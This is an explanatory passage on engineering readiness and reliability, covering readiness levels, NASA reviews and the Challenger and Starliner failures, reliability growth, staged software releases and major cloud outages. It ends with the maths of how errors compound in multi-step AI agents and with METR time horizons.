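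In its 2006 assessment of major weapon programs, GAO found that development costs had risen by about 5% on average in programs that began with mature technology, and by about 35% in programs that did not. One of the worst cases in an earlier GAO study was the Army's Comanche helicopter. It began with key technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5, and its development costs roughly doubled.

These figures are observational, because GAO compared programs as it found them. Programs that begin with immature technology tend to be the most ambitious, and might have overrun their budgets even if they had waited for it to mature. Optimistic managers may also be more likely both to start early and to underestimate the cost. A low readiness level at the start is a good warning sign, but the comparison can't show how much money a program would save by waiting.

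### Grading the connections

Forbes (2009) writes in *System Readiness Level Update* that readiness levels for individual parts leave out the connections between them, where most complex systems fail. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2006), at the Stevens Institute of Technology, proposed Integration Readiness Levels (IRLs) to grade each connection. Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009) published criteria for assigning these levels.

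On the nine-level version, a connection is at level 1 when engineers have identified what the two parts must exchange. At level 3 the parts are compatible, at level 6 each can interpret and use what the other sends, and at level 7 tests have verified the connection. Level 9 again requires use in real missions. The booking agent's time-zone fault could easily go unnoticed at level 3, because London time and UTC can be written in the same format, but engineers should find it when they gather the evidence for level 6.

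The System Readiness Level (SRL) combines the grades for parts and connections into one score. In the booking agent, for example, the language model is at technology level 7, the permission service at 9 and the calendar connector at 5. The model sends requests to the permission service over a connection at level 7, and the service passes approved requests to the connector over a connection at level 3. The model and the connector don't communicate directly.

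Sauser and colleagues divide every level by 9 and give each part a perfect connection to itself. The score for part i is then the average, over itself and every part j it connects to, of

(IRL between i and j ÷ 9) × (technology level of j ÷ 9)

| Part | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | (9×7 + 7×9) ÷ (2×81) | 0.78 |
| Permission service | (7×7 + 9×9 + 3×5) ÷ (3×81) | 0.60 |
| Calendar connector | (3×9 + 9×5) ÷ (2×81) | 0.44 |

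The average of the three, 0.61, is the score for the whole system. The separate scores are useful because they direct attention to the connector, but the 0.61 is hard to interpret. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objected that several major defence programs had begun using the score before anyone had properly examined its mathematics. Multiplying readiness levels treats them as quantities, but they are ordinal, so they rank parts without measuring how far apart they are. The step from 3 to 5 may take a week and the step from 5 to 7 a year.

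The choice of numerical labels for readiness levels can change a decision. Suppose the hospital can either raise the connector from 5 to 7 or raise its link with the permission service from 3 to 5, but not both. The first option gives a system score of 0.652 and the second 0.657, which favors improving the link. But any labels that keep the levels in order would be equally legitimate, including the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 81. With squares, the first option gives 0.480 and the second 0.467, which favors improving the connector.

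The average can also hide a gap that stops the system from working. If the link between the permission service and the connector were at level 1, no booking could get through, but the system score would fall only from 0.61 to 0.56. A manager would do better to look at the full list of levels and start with the lowest.

### Levels for machine learning

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scale to software that learns from data, with levels from 0 to 9. The early levels cover research, and around level 5 the work passes from researchers to product engineers. Level 7 covers integration with other software. At level 8 the team tests the system under live conditions, for example by running it beside the old version without letting it act. At level 9 the team deploys the system and watches for changes in the incoming data.

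A review at each level determines whether the component may move up, and a "TRL card" records its data, tests and known limits. Components can also move down, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. If integration reveals that the training data left out a group of patients, the model goes back to an earlier level. The booking agent would need a switchback whenever the supplier changed the language model, because the hospital would not have tested the new one. Lavin and colleagues' case studies show that teams can use the scheme, but they do not compare these teams with similar ones that worked without it, so how much it helps is unclear.

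### NASA's sequence of reviews

NASA's systems engineering rules set out a series of reviews for the whole project. The main ones for a spacecraft are:

| Review | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| System requirements | The requirements are complete enough to meet the mission's goals |
| System definition | The proposed architecture can meet the requirements |
| Preliminary design | The design meets them at acceptable risk and cost |
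| Critical design | The design is detailed enough to build and test |
| System integration | Parts, people and facilities are ready for assembly |
| Operational readiness | The finished system, its operators and their procedures are ready |
| Flight readiness | The vehicle and everyone supporting it are ready to fly safely |

Each review has entry criteria, which the team must meet before the meeting, and success criteria, which it must meet to pass. A critical design review, for example, needs a detailed design and a record of how the team dealt with problems from the preliminary review. NASA normally wants new technology to reach level 6 by the preliminary design review, since changing the design gets expensive after that.

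Few projects reach a review with everything finished. The reviewers list each open item with an owner and a due date, and may let the project continue on condition that the team closes it. By the flight readiness review, the team can only fix the item, delay the launch, or ask NASA to accept the risk and fly with the part unchanged. A waiver is written permission to fly without meeting a requirement, and the flight rationale is the argument that flying with a known problem is safe enough.

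The managers of each element sign that it is ready, and a senior official makes the final decision. Engineering, safety and medical officials who do not report to the project manager must agree to waivers in their fields, and representatives of the crew must consent to the risk. Anyone who disagrees can file a formal dissent. The dissenter and the manager write down the facts and their positions, then take the dispute to the next level of management, and it can go as high as the NASA Administrator. NASA strengthened these arrangements after the Columbia accident, because engineers had worried about the foam strike but the managers who could have acted did not.

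Readiness levels and reviews do not by themselves make a spacecraft more reliable. A review can expose missing evidence, which may lead the team to run a test or repair a part, and it can stop a launch. Suppose 70% of the vehicles that come up for review have a reliability of 0.99 and the other 30% have 0.90. If they all fly, 3.7% fail. If the reviewers stop 60% of the less reliable vehicles and 10% of the more reliable ones, only 2.4% of those that fly will fail, although no vehicle has improved. If the reviewers can't tell the two groups apart, or can't stop a launch, the failure rate stays at 3.7%. The same limits apply to AI developers' release reviews.

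### The night before Challenger

Challenger had already passed its flight readiness review when forecasters predicted freezing temperatures for the night before its launch on 28 January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the O-rings in the joints would seal too slowly in the cold. In a teleconference with NASA on the evening of 27 January, they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest joint flown so far.

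The engineers had trouble defending that limit, because hot gas had also got past a seal during a launch at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. They returned about half an hour later and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead.

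The engineers had better evidence than they realized, but nobody on the call compared the temperatures of all the earlier flights. The presidential commission later did, and found heat damage to the O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

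The safeguards for stopping the launch also failed. Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, although a vehicle's makers normally have to show that it is safe. The officials with the final say never heard about the dispute because Mulloy did not tell them. In 1985, NASA had also placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring erosion, but Mulloy had waived it for each of the six launches before this one.

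### Starliner

In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to reach the International Space Station. The flight went badly even though NASA by then had a formal dissent process and independent technical officials.

After a problem with a rocket valve stopped a launch attempt in May, engineers found a small helium leak in one of the capsule's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters. SpaceNews reports that officials blamed a single defective seal. Steve Stich, the manager of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, was confident there was no common cause because the other thrusters were not leaking. More leaks appeared in flight, and the investigators later recommended fixes for leaks caused by incompatible materials, which could affect many seals.

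The leak also led engineers to examine the rest of the propulsion system, where they found a weakness that years of reviews had missed. If two neighbouring thruster housings failed, the capsule could lose every planned way of firing its engines to leave orbit. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Boeing, ULA Decide to Proceed with Starliner CFT on June 1* (2024), the engineers devised a backup that used only four small thrusters, in two burns of about ten minutes each, 80 minutes apart. Boeing called the double failure very remote because it made up less than 1% of the possible combinations of failures. But that share is not the probability of a double failure, and neighbouring housings could easily fail from the same cause.

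NASA then held an extra readiness review to evaluate "issue closure and flight rationale", and the teams polled "go". As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers got four of them working again, and the capsule docked. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in orbit. During the empty return, a thruster in Starliner's crew module also failed. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that losing the one remaining thruster for that direction would have killed any crew aboard.

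Tests before the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes a letter in which Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, wrote that the investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight without settling the question of heat, so the readiness review treated an unresolved problem as closed.

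NASA's inspector general found in *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that the agency had also been overconfident because Boeing had a long history in spaceflight and was using parts that had already flown. NASA had a limited right to see Boeing's flight simulator data but never used that right, so it did not fully analyze the simulation failures.

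Pressure to fly weakened the reviews further. NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, and many witnesses believed that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. According to The Space Review, the planned launch was no more than six months away for 41 months of the five years before the flight. Some staff felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, just as Thiokol's engineers had felt they had to show that Challenger was unsafe to launch. A unanimous "go" is weak evidence when people who disagree have learned to keep quiet, and one person told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed", according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

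After Starliner docked, NASA did use its power to stop, keeping the astronauts on the station after a bitter debate over their return. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Emily B reports in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026) that the next flight will launch without a crew in January 2027. Astronauts will have to wait until 2028 because of further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

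### The Artemis II heat shield

A waiver or flight rationale can be reasonable if the team understands the problem. In 2022 NASA sent its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I, and the heat shield came back with charred material missing in 103 places. NASA decided to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with the same shield design.

Engineers reproduced the damage to the Artemis I heat shield in a ground facility that blasts samples with hot gas. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and come down again, which let gas build up inside the shield and crack it. NASA therefore shortened the distance that Artemis II could fly between entering the atmosphere and landing, so that the shield would spend less time in the temperature range that had caused the damage.

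Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reports that Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, called the decision to fly the crew "playing Russian roulette" with their lives. He had a point, because this shield had never flown on the new path, and the first attempt would carry people. An uncrewed flight would have tested the fix without risking anyone, though it would have taken NASA more time and money.

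Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, and NASA (2026) reported a safe splashdown on 10 April. The crew's survival alone doesn't show that Camarda was wrong, since a flight with a one-in-six chance of disaster would still succeed five times out of six. The condition of the shield is better evidence. NASA found material missing in nine places, a more than tenfold reduction, and its experts judged that the capsule performed as they had predicted. This supports their explanation of the damage and the decision based on it. NASA still changed the shield's material for Artemis III so that gas can pass through it more evenly.

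### Testing every stage at once

The evidence available at a review depends on the order in which engineers test the parts. Wernher von Braun's team at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center preferred to test rockets stage by stage. The first four flights of its Saturn I, from 1961 to 1963, carried dummy upper stages, and the fifth was the first with a live second stage. The team expected to test the much larger Saturn V in the same way.

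In late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight office, ordered an "all-up" test of the Saturn V. Instead of being tested step by step, the rocket would make its first flight with all three stages live and a real spacecraft on top. Mueller argued that step-by-step testing used up flights on versions of the rocket that nobody intended to use.

When flights are scarce, all-up testing, in which every stage is live from the first flight, gives the upper stages more trials. Suppose each stage works 80% of the time on early flights. The third stage gets a trial only if the first two work, which happens on 64% of flights, so five all-up flights give it about 3.2 trials. If the team instead adds one live stage per flight, the third stage is live on only three of the five flights and gets about 1.9 trials. All-up flights also test the connections between stages from the start.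 But a first-stage failure destroys two live upper stages and a spacecraft, and several faults on one flight are harder to untangle.

The first Saturn V flew well in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third-stage engine would not restart. Engineers traced the first shutdown and the failed restart to a thin fuel line. During ground tests, air had frozen or condensed around the cold line and damped its vibration. At high altitude there was too little air for this, and the line broke. It had passed its tests but was still unverified. The second engine to shut down was sound, but crossed wires had sent it a command meant for its failed neighbour, a fault that testing the engines separately could not reveal.

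NASA reproduced the fuel-line failure in a vacuum chamber, fixed it, and put three astronauts on the next Saturn V, which took Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968. That was a bold decision after one good flight and one bad one, but engineers had also fired every Saturn V stage on the ground before launch. The Soviet Union tested its own Moon rocket, the N1, all-up without a stand that could fire the complete first stage and its 30 engines. All four N1s launched between 1969 and 1972 failed while the first stage was still attached, so the flights never tested the upper stages. The missing stand is probably only part of the explanation, because the program was also short of money and time.

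## Learning from early failures and releasing in steps

Soviet engineers changed the N1 after each failure, and the fourth flew longer than any of the first three. Reliability growth is the rise in reliability as a team finds failures in testing or use and removes their causes. A simple model describes how fast reliability usually rises, and a team can use it to estimate how reliable its system is now and how much more testing it needs.

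### How quickly failures become rarer

In the early 1960s J. T. Duane of General Electric studied the test records of five kinds of equipment, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, explains that his relationship applies to programs that modify the equipment promptly after each failure. When an analyst plots the total number of failures against total test time, both on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. The equation of that line is

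N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t hours, λ sets the overall level and β is the slope. If β is 1, failures keep coming at the same rate. If β is below 1, they become rarer.

Larry Crow of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) developed a statistical version of Duane's model, which GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* dates to a 1972 report. In the Crow-AMSAA model, failures occur at random, but at a rate that changes during testing. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) gives this rate as λβt^(β−1), or β × N(t) ÷ t. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* notes that analysts can use the model to calculate confidence intervals and check how well it fits the data, which Duane's line alone did not allow.

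Suppose a system fails 20 times in its first 100 hours of testing and β is 0.6. On average it failed every 5 hours, but the failures were more frequent at the start. At the 100-hour mark, the failure rate is 0.6 × 20 ÷ 100, or 0.12 an hour, which is about 8 hours between failures. If the engineers keep fixing faults as successfully, the time between failures rises to 21 hours after 1,000 hours of testing.

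| Total hours of testing | Total failures so far | Hours between failures at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 317 | 53 |
| 50,000 | 833 | 100 |

Each doubling of the time between failures takes 5.7 times as much total testing. If the engineers stop making fixes after 1,000 hours of testing, the system stays at one failure every 21 hours.

The forecast is also much less certain than the table suggests. If the team estimated β from those 20 failures alone, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.37 to 0.89. The time between failures at 1,000 hours could then be anywhere from 7 hours, which is no improvement, to 59 hours.

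### When the curve misleads

A system's failure rate can fall without its design improving. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* counts only permanent improvements to the design or manufacturing process as reliability growth, not repairs or temporary fixes. Suppose a plant buys 100 pumps, of which 90 fail on average once every 1,000 hours and 10 fail once every 10 hours. At first, the plant has about 1.1 pump failures an hour. After the ten bad pumps break and staff throw them out, the rate falls to 0.09 an hour, a drop of more than 90%. But the next 100 pumps from the same factory will probably include ten bad ones too.

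Fixes can also add faults. If one repair in five introduces a new fault, removing 100 faults takes about 125 repairs, and a new fault may be worse than the one it replaced. The problem is harder with machine learning, because engineers usually can't change one behavior without affecting others. Retraining the booking agent to understand "I may be late" might make it misread some other phrase. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that repairs to such systems may only make the failure rate rise and fall without clear improvement.

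A growth record applies only to the conditions in which the team collected it. The guidance software on the first Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. A number became too large for the space the software had set aside for it, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Bishop and colleagues describe the control system's probability of destroying the rocket as 100%.

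The amount of use can change as well. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies in California dropped out of self-driving mode. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the events came in clusters. After allowing for the clustering, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change, while Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement.

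Rare, severe failures hardly affect the curve, because it counts every failure equally and most failures are of the frequent kinds. A fault that causes one failure in 10,000 hours has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 hours of testing. If the booking agent's 80 failures are all late text reminders, the curve shows how quickly the team is reducing late reminders, but the team can't use it to predict when the agent will first wrongly cancel a cancer scan. A separate curve for severe failures would track them directly, but there are usually too few to fit a line.

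### New rockets

For a rocket, the model can count launches instead of hours. The following records show large differences between early and later flights:

| Rocket | Early flights that failed | Later flights that failed |
|---|---|---|
| V-2 | 16 of 18 | 20 to 25% in combat, by Carhart's estimate |
| Falcon 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Ariane 5 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 97 |
| Space Shuttle | 1 of 25 | 1 of 110 |

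The Ariane 5 figures include partial failures, such as leaving a satellite in the wrong orbit. The record for SpaceX's small Falcon 1 is too short to prove much, since two successes in a row are compatible with a reliability as low as 0.22 at 95% confidence.

These four rockets had later flights because their owners kept paying for them. The Soviet Union cancelled the N1 after four failures, so nobody knows how reliable it would have become. Comparing early and late flights therefore exaggerates how much a new design improves on average. A new rocket doesn't have to fail first, since the Saturn V and the Shuttle both succeeded on their first flights. But a customer with an expensive satellite still has good reason to avoid a new rocket's first flight.

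### Releasing software in steps

A rocket's first flight puts the whole vehicle at risk. Software teams can learn from failures with less damage by giving a new version to a few users first and widening its use only if nothing goes wrong.

Before release, many teams hold a production readiness review, much like NASA's operational readiness review. The engineers who will run the service check that it has enough capacity, that its alarms reach someone on duty, and that someone has practiced restoring the old version. The team may also put the new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the code on or off without installing anything. The hospital could install a new version of the booking agent on Monday with its cancellation feature switched off, then turn it on for one clinic on Thursday.

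Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses canary releases. A new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then from a growing percentage of customers, starting with those who don't pay. Each team decides beforehand which measurements will count as failure, how long to wait between steps and what to do if a step fails. If the measurements cross the limit, the system automatically returns to the previous version. Strict limits catch more faults but cause more false alarms, so the teams set them differently for different services.

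### What a canary can see

By the formula for failure-free tests, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests has a 95% chance of appearing within about 300,000 requests. A large web service can send that many through a canary in hours, but a hospital can't. For each step, the table shows the rarest fault that has a 95% chance of appearing within one day.

| Share of traffic | Service with 10 million requests a day | Hospital with 1,000 requests a day |
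|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 34 |
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 334 |

The hospital would have to run the agent for all its patients for 300 days to see a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests. With a canary release to 1% of patients, it would need 82 years.

These figures assume that someone recognizes the fault the first time it occurs, which is reasonable for a crash. But suppose one booking request in 1,000 already fails for ordinary reasons, and the new version adds one more failure per 10,000 requests. 30,000 requests would probably be enough to find the new failures if they looked different from the old ones. If they look the same, the team has to detect a 10% rise in the overall failure rate, which takes about 1.1 million requests for a 95% chance of detection and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

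A canary can't show harm that takes longer to appear than the canary lasts. If the agent books appointments six weeks ahead at the wrong clinic, the first patient goes to the wrong place six weeks later. There would be no complaints during a two-day canary, even if every booking was wrong. The hospital would do better to have someone check a sample of bookings on the day the agent makes them.

### Three outages that skipped the steps

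A staged release protects users only from changes that go through the stages. In three large outages, the companies released their programs carefully, but the data that controlled those programs went out almost instantly.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It tests new versions of the program extensively, but it also sends customers frequent small files of rules for detecting attacks. In February 2024 it introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, although the program supplied values for only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tests used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard in that field.

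CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released another update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. One of the update's new rules did check the 21st field, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed, which also crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers went into reboot loops. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but many of the computers could not stay on long enough to download a replacement, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

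CrowdStrike had relied on its earlier tests, an automatic validator and the success of previous rules, according to a statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. None of these covered the 21st field. The validator assumed that the program would supply 21 values, and the previous rules had never used the last one. The missing safeguard was a staged release of the rules. CrowdStrike has since added this, along with a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list.

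Google's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May, Google had added a new quota check and released the code region by region. The code ran only when a policy needed it, and none did, so it went untested for two weeks. Then someone added a policy with blank fields, which Google's database copied around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region.

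The missing barrier was a feature flag. Google's report says that with a flag, engineers would have turned the check on for internal projects first and caught the fault in staging. Google promised to put flags on all changes to critical programs and to spread global data in steps. It also decided that if a check in Service Control breaks, requests should go through anyway. That is sensible for quotas, but a hospital should not do the same with its permission service, because a broken check would then let anyone open any patient's record.

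At Cloudflare, the unchecked part was a file that helps its software tell bots from people. The software allowed for 200 features, or traits of a request, and normally used about 60. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate features and pushed it over the limit. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file went to every machine on the network and that the software failed when loading it. The file did not go through a canary release, in which a few machines receive a change first, and the software had no safe default to use when it received a bad file.

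Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, but this made the fault harder to diagnose. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if it came from a part that engineers had already changed. So the network kept failing and recovering, which looked more like an attack than a mistake. Engineers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC and restored most traffic at 14:30, after they put back an earlier copy of the file.

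Companies send this kind of data quickly because attackers move quickly. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, when it rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. For about 25 minutes, 28% of the applications behind its network went down. But the faults in the three larger outages would probably have appeared within minutes on the first few machines to use the new data. A delay that short does little harm even in an emergency, and Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change the whole network at once.

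Improving release procedures can introduce new faults. Cloudflare (2026) explains that an outage on 20 February 2026 came from a change meant to replace a risky manual process with a safer automatic one. The change was part of the program Cloudflare began after its 2025 outages. In May 2026 the company announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both 2025 outages.

### When safe operation justifies the next step

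A canary release that runs without trouble is evidence for a wider release, but the team still has to decide how much wider. Bishop and colleagues calculate this for driverless vehicles using conservative Bayesian inference. Their only starting assumption is the assessor's confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. After a period without a mishap, the method gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that will, with a chosen probability, also be free of mishaps.

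| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence in no faults needed for 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who starts 92% sure can authorize five times as much operation as the fleet has completed. After 1,000 safe trips, the next step is 5,000 trips, and after a total of 6,000 safe trips, it is 30,000. In the last row, experience adds almost nothing to the prior confidence.

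A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Adding five times the operation so far brings the total to six times its present value, which takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long as the fleet has been running. One safe year therefore justifies about 1.45 more years, compared with five for a fleet of constant size. Bishop and colleagues also consider a pilot of five vehicles that runs for two years before ten new vehicles start arriving each month. The horizon drops to 10 months when production starts. If only three vehicles a month arrive during the first year of production, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

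The calculation assumes that the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same, so a summer of safe driving doesn't justify confidence about driving in winter. It also assumes that there have been no mishaps so far and that the assessor has good grounds for the prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions can hold for a driverless train or a factory crane. For cars on public roads, they would use the method only in early testing, because the software changes often and nobody can be confident that a complex machine-learning system has no faults. The booking agent is more like the car than the crane. For such systems, they suggest the weaker claim that failures are too rare to matter over the short period in question.

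Even a car that meets its target will eventually have a mishap. If the target is one mishap in 100 million kilometres, a car that just meets it has about a 10% chance of a mishap in its first 10 million. If that happens, the method gives no confidence in the car, because it can't distinguish bad luck from a bad design.

Growing the fleet slowly means that fewer vehicles carry a fault when the first mishap reveals it, but the method doesn't make a faulty system safer. If the assessor is rightly 92% sure that there are no faults, the chance of any mishap is at most 8%, however fast the fleet grows.

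The argument for going slowly is strongest when the safety analysis itself might be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong assessments. Strigini (2025) considers an analysis that puts the risk of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission, with a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100. The average risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Completing 300 missions without a mishap would reduce the average risk to about 1 in 18,000, which further analysis of the 1-in-10-million case could not do.

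### When releasing in steps doesn't help

A canary release finds a fault when it affects a user. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 requests, the 300,000 requests needed to reveal it would include three failures on average. Automatic rollback might limit these to one, which is acceptable if the result is an error message. But if the failure kills someone, the canary detects the fault only after the death it was supposed to prevent.

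Rollback restores the software but doesn't undo what it has already done. Restoring the previous version of the booking agent can't give a patient back a scan slot that someone else has taken. AI developers who publish a model's weights have the same problem, since they can't recall the copies. Sometimes the old version won't even run, because the new one has saved data in a format the old one can't read. A team can often make a step reversible before taking it. For example, the hospital could wait 24 hours before offering any slot the agent cancels to someone else, which would give patients time to object to the text message.

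Some systems also behave differently at full scale. Suppose a national version of the agent fails when two of its requests target the same slot in the same second. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the traffic, so a canary with 1% of the traffic has one ten-thousandth of the collisions. A fault that would occur 50 times a day after full release would appear about once in 200 days during the canary.

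Recovery can depend on scale too. Google had built an emergency switch for its new quota check and turned the check off everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Making each copy wait a random time before trying again would have spread the load, but testing in a small region would probably not have revealed the need for this. Engineers can look for such faults by sending artificial traffic at full volume to a copy of the system before real users depend on the system.

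## How errors add up when an AI agent takes many steps

An AI agent does a task in steps, and later steps rely on earlier ones. The hospital's booking agent reads a message, looks up the patient, searches the calendar and books a slot. If any wrong step makes the task fail, the steps form a series system. By the product rule, an agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps.

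Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps an agent can complete with a chosen probability s:

n = ln s / ln p

| Reliability of each step | Longest task completed at least 50% of the time | At least 80% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 2 | none |
| 0.99 | 68 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

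Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can hide a lot of progress on long tasks.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for recovery from mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of these mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then ruin the task, and the longest task the agent can complete at least half the time grows from 68 steps to 692. A per-step error rate is therefore of little use for predicting success on long tasks unless someone has also measured how often the agent recovers.

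Steps may also depend on each other. An agent that is right on 99% of steps makes 0.69 mistakes on average in a 69-step task. If its mistakes come in bunches of five, there are only about 0.14 bunches per run, and 87% of runs contain no mistakes. Bunching therefore helps when a single mistake ruins the task, just as shared failures slightly help any other series system. But if the agent could have recovered from the first mistake, bunching makes recovery harder because the agent now has five mistakes to repair.

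Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. The average is still 99%, but the agent completes 60% of 69-step tasks and 25% of 690-step tasks, compared with 50% and 0.1% if every step had a 99% chance of success. The completion rates are higher because the agent still finishes many of the easier tasks at lengths where it almost always fails the harder ones.

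### A half-life for AI agents

Steps are hard to count because one analyst may count a single step where another counts five. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success declines as tasks get longer. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord supposed that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

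S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. How finely the analyst divides the task makes no difference.

The rule also gives the horizon at any success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon 1/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do only about nine minutes of work with 99% reliability. METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Faster doubling would shorten the lag in proportion.

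METR's tests at the time used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Ord found that the half-life curve fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he judged this by eye. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord thought the difference was within the noise.

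The half-life rule was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from Anthropic. On the same older suite of tasks, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. From that 50% horizon, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. It also predicts that the model would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, while METR's curve gives a failure rate of 20%.

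People don't fit the rule either. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data mix strong and weak workers.

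### Whether the hazard falls during a task

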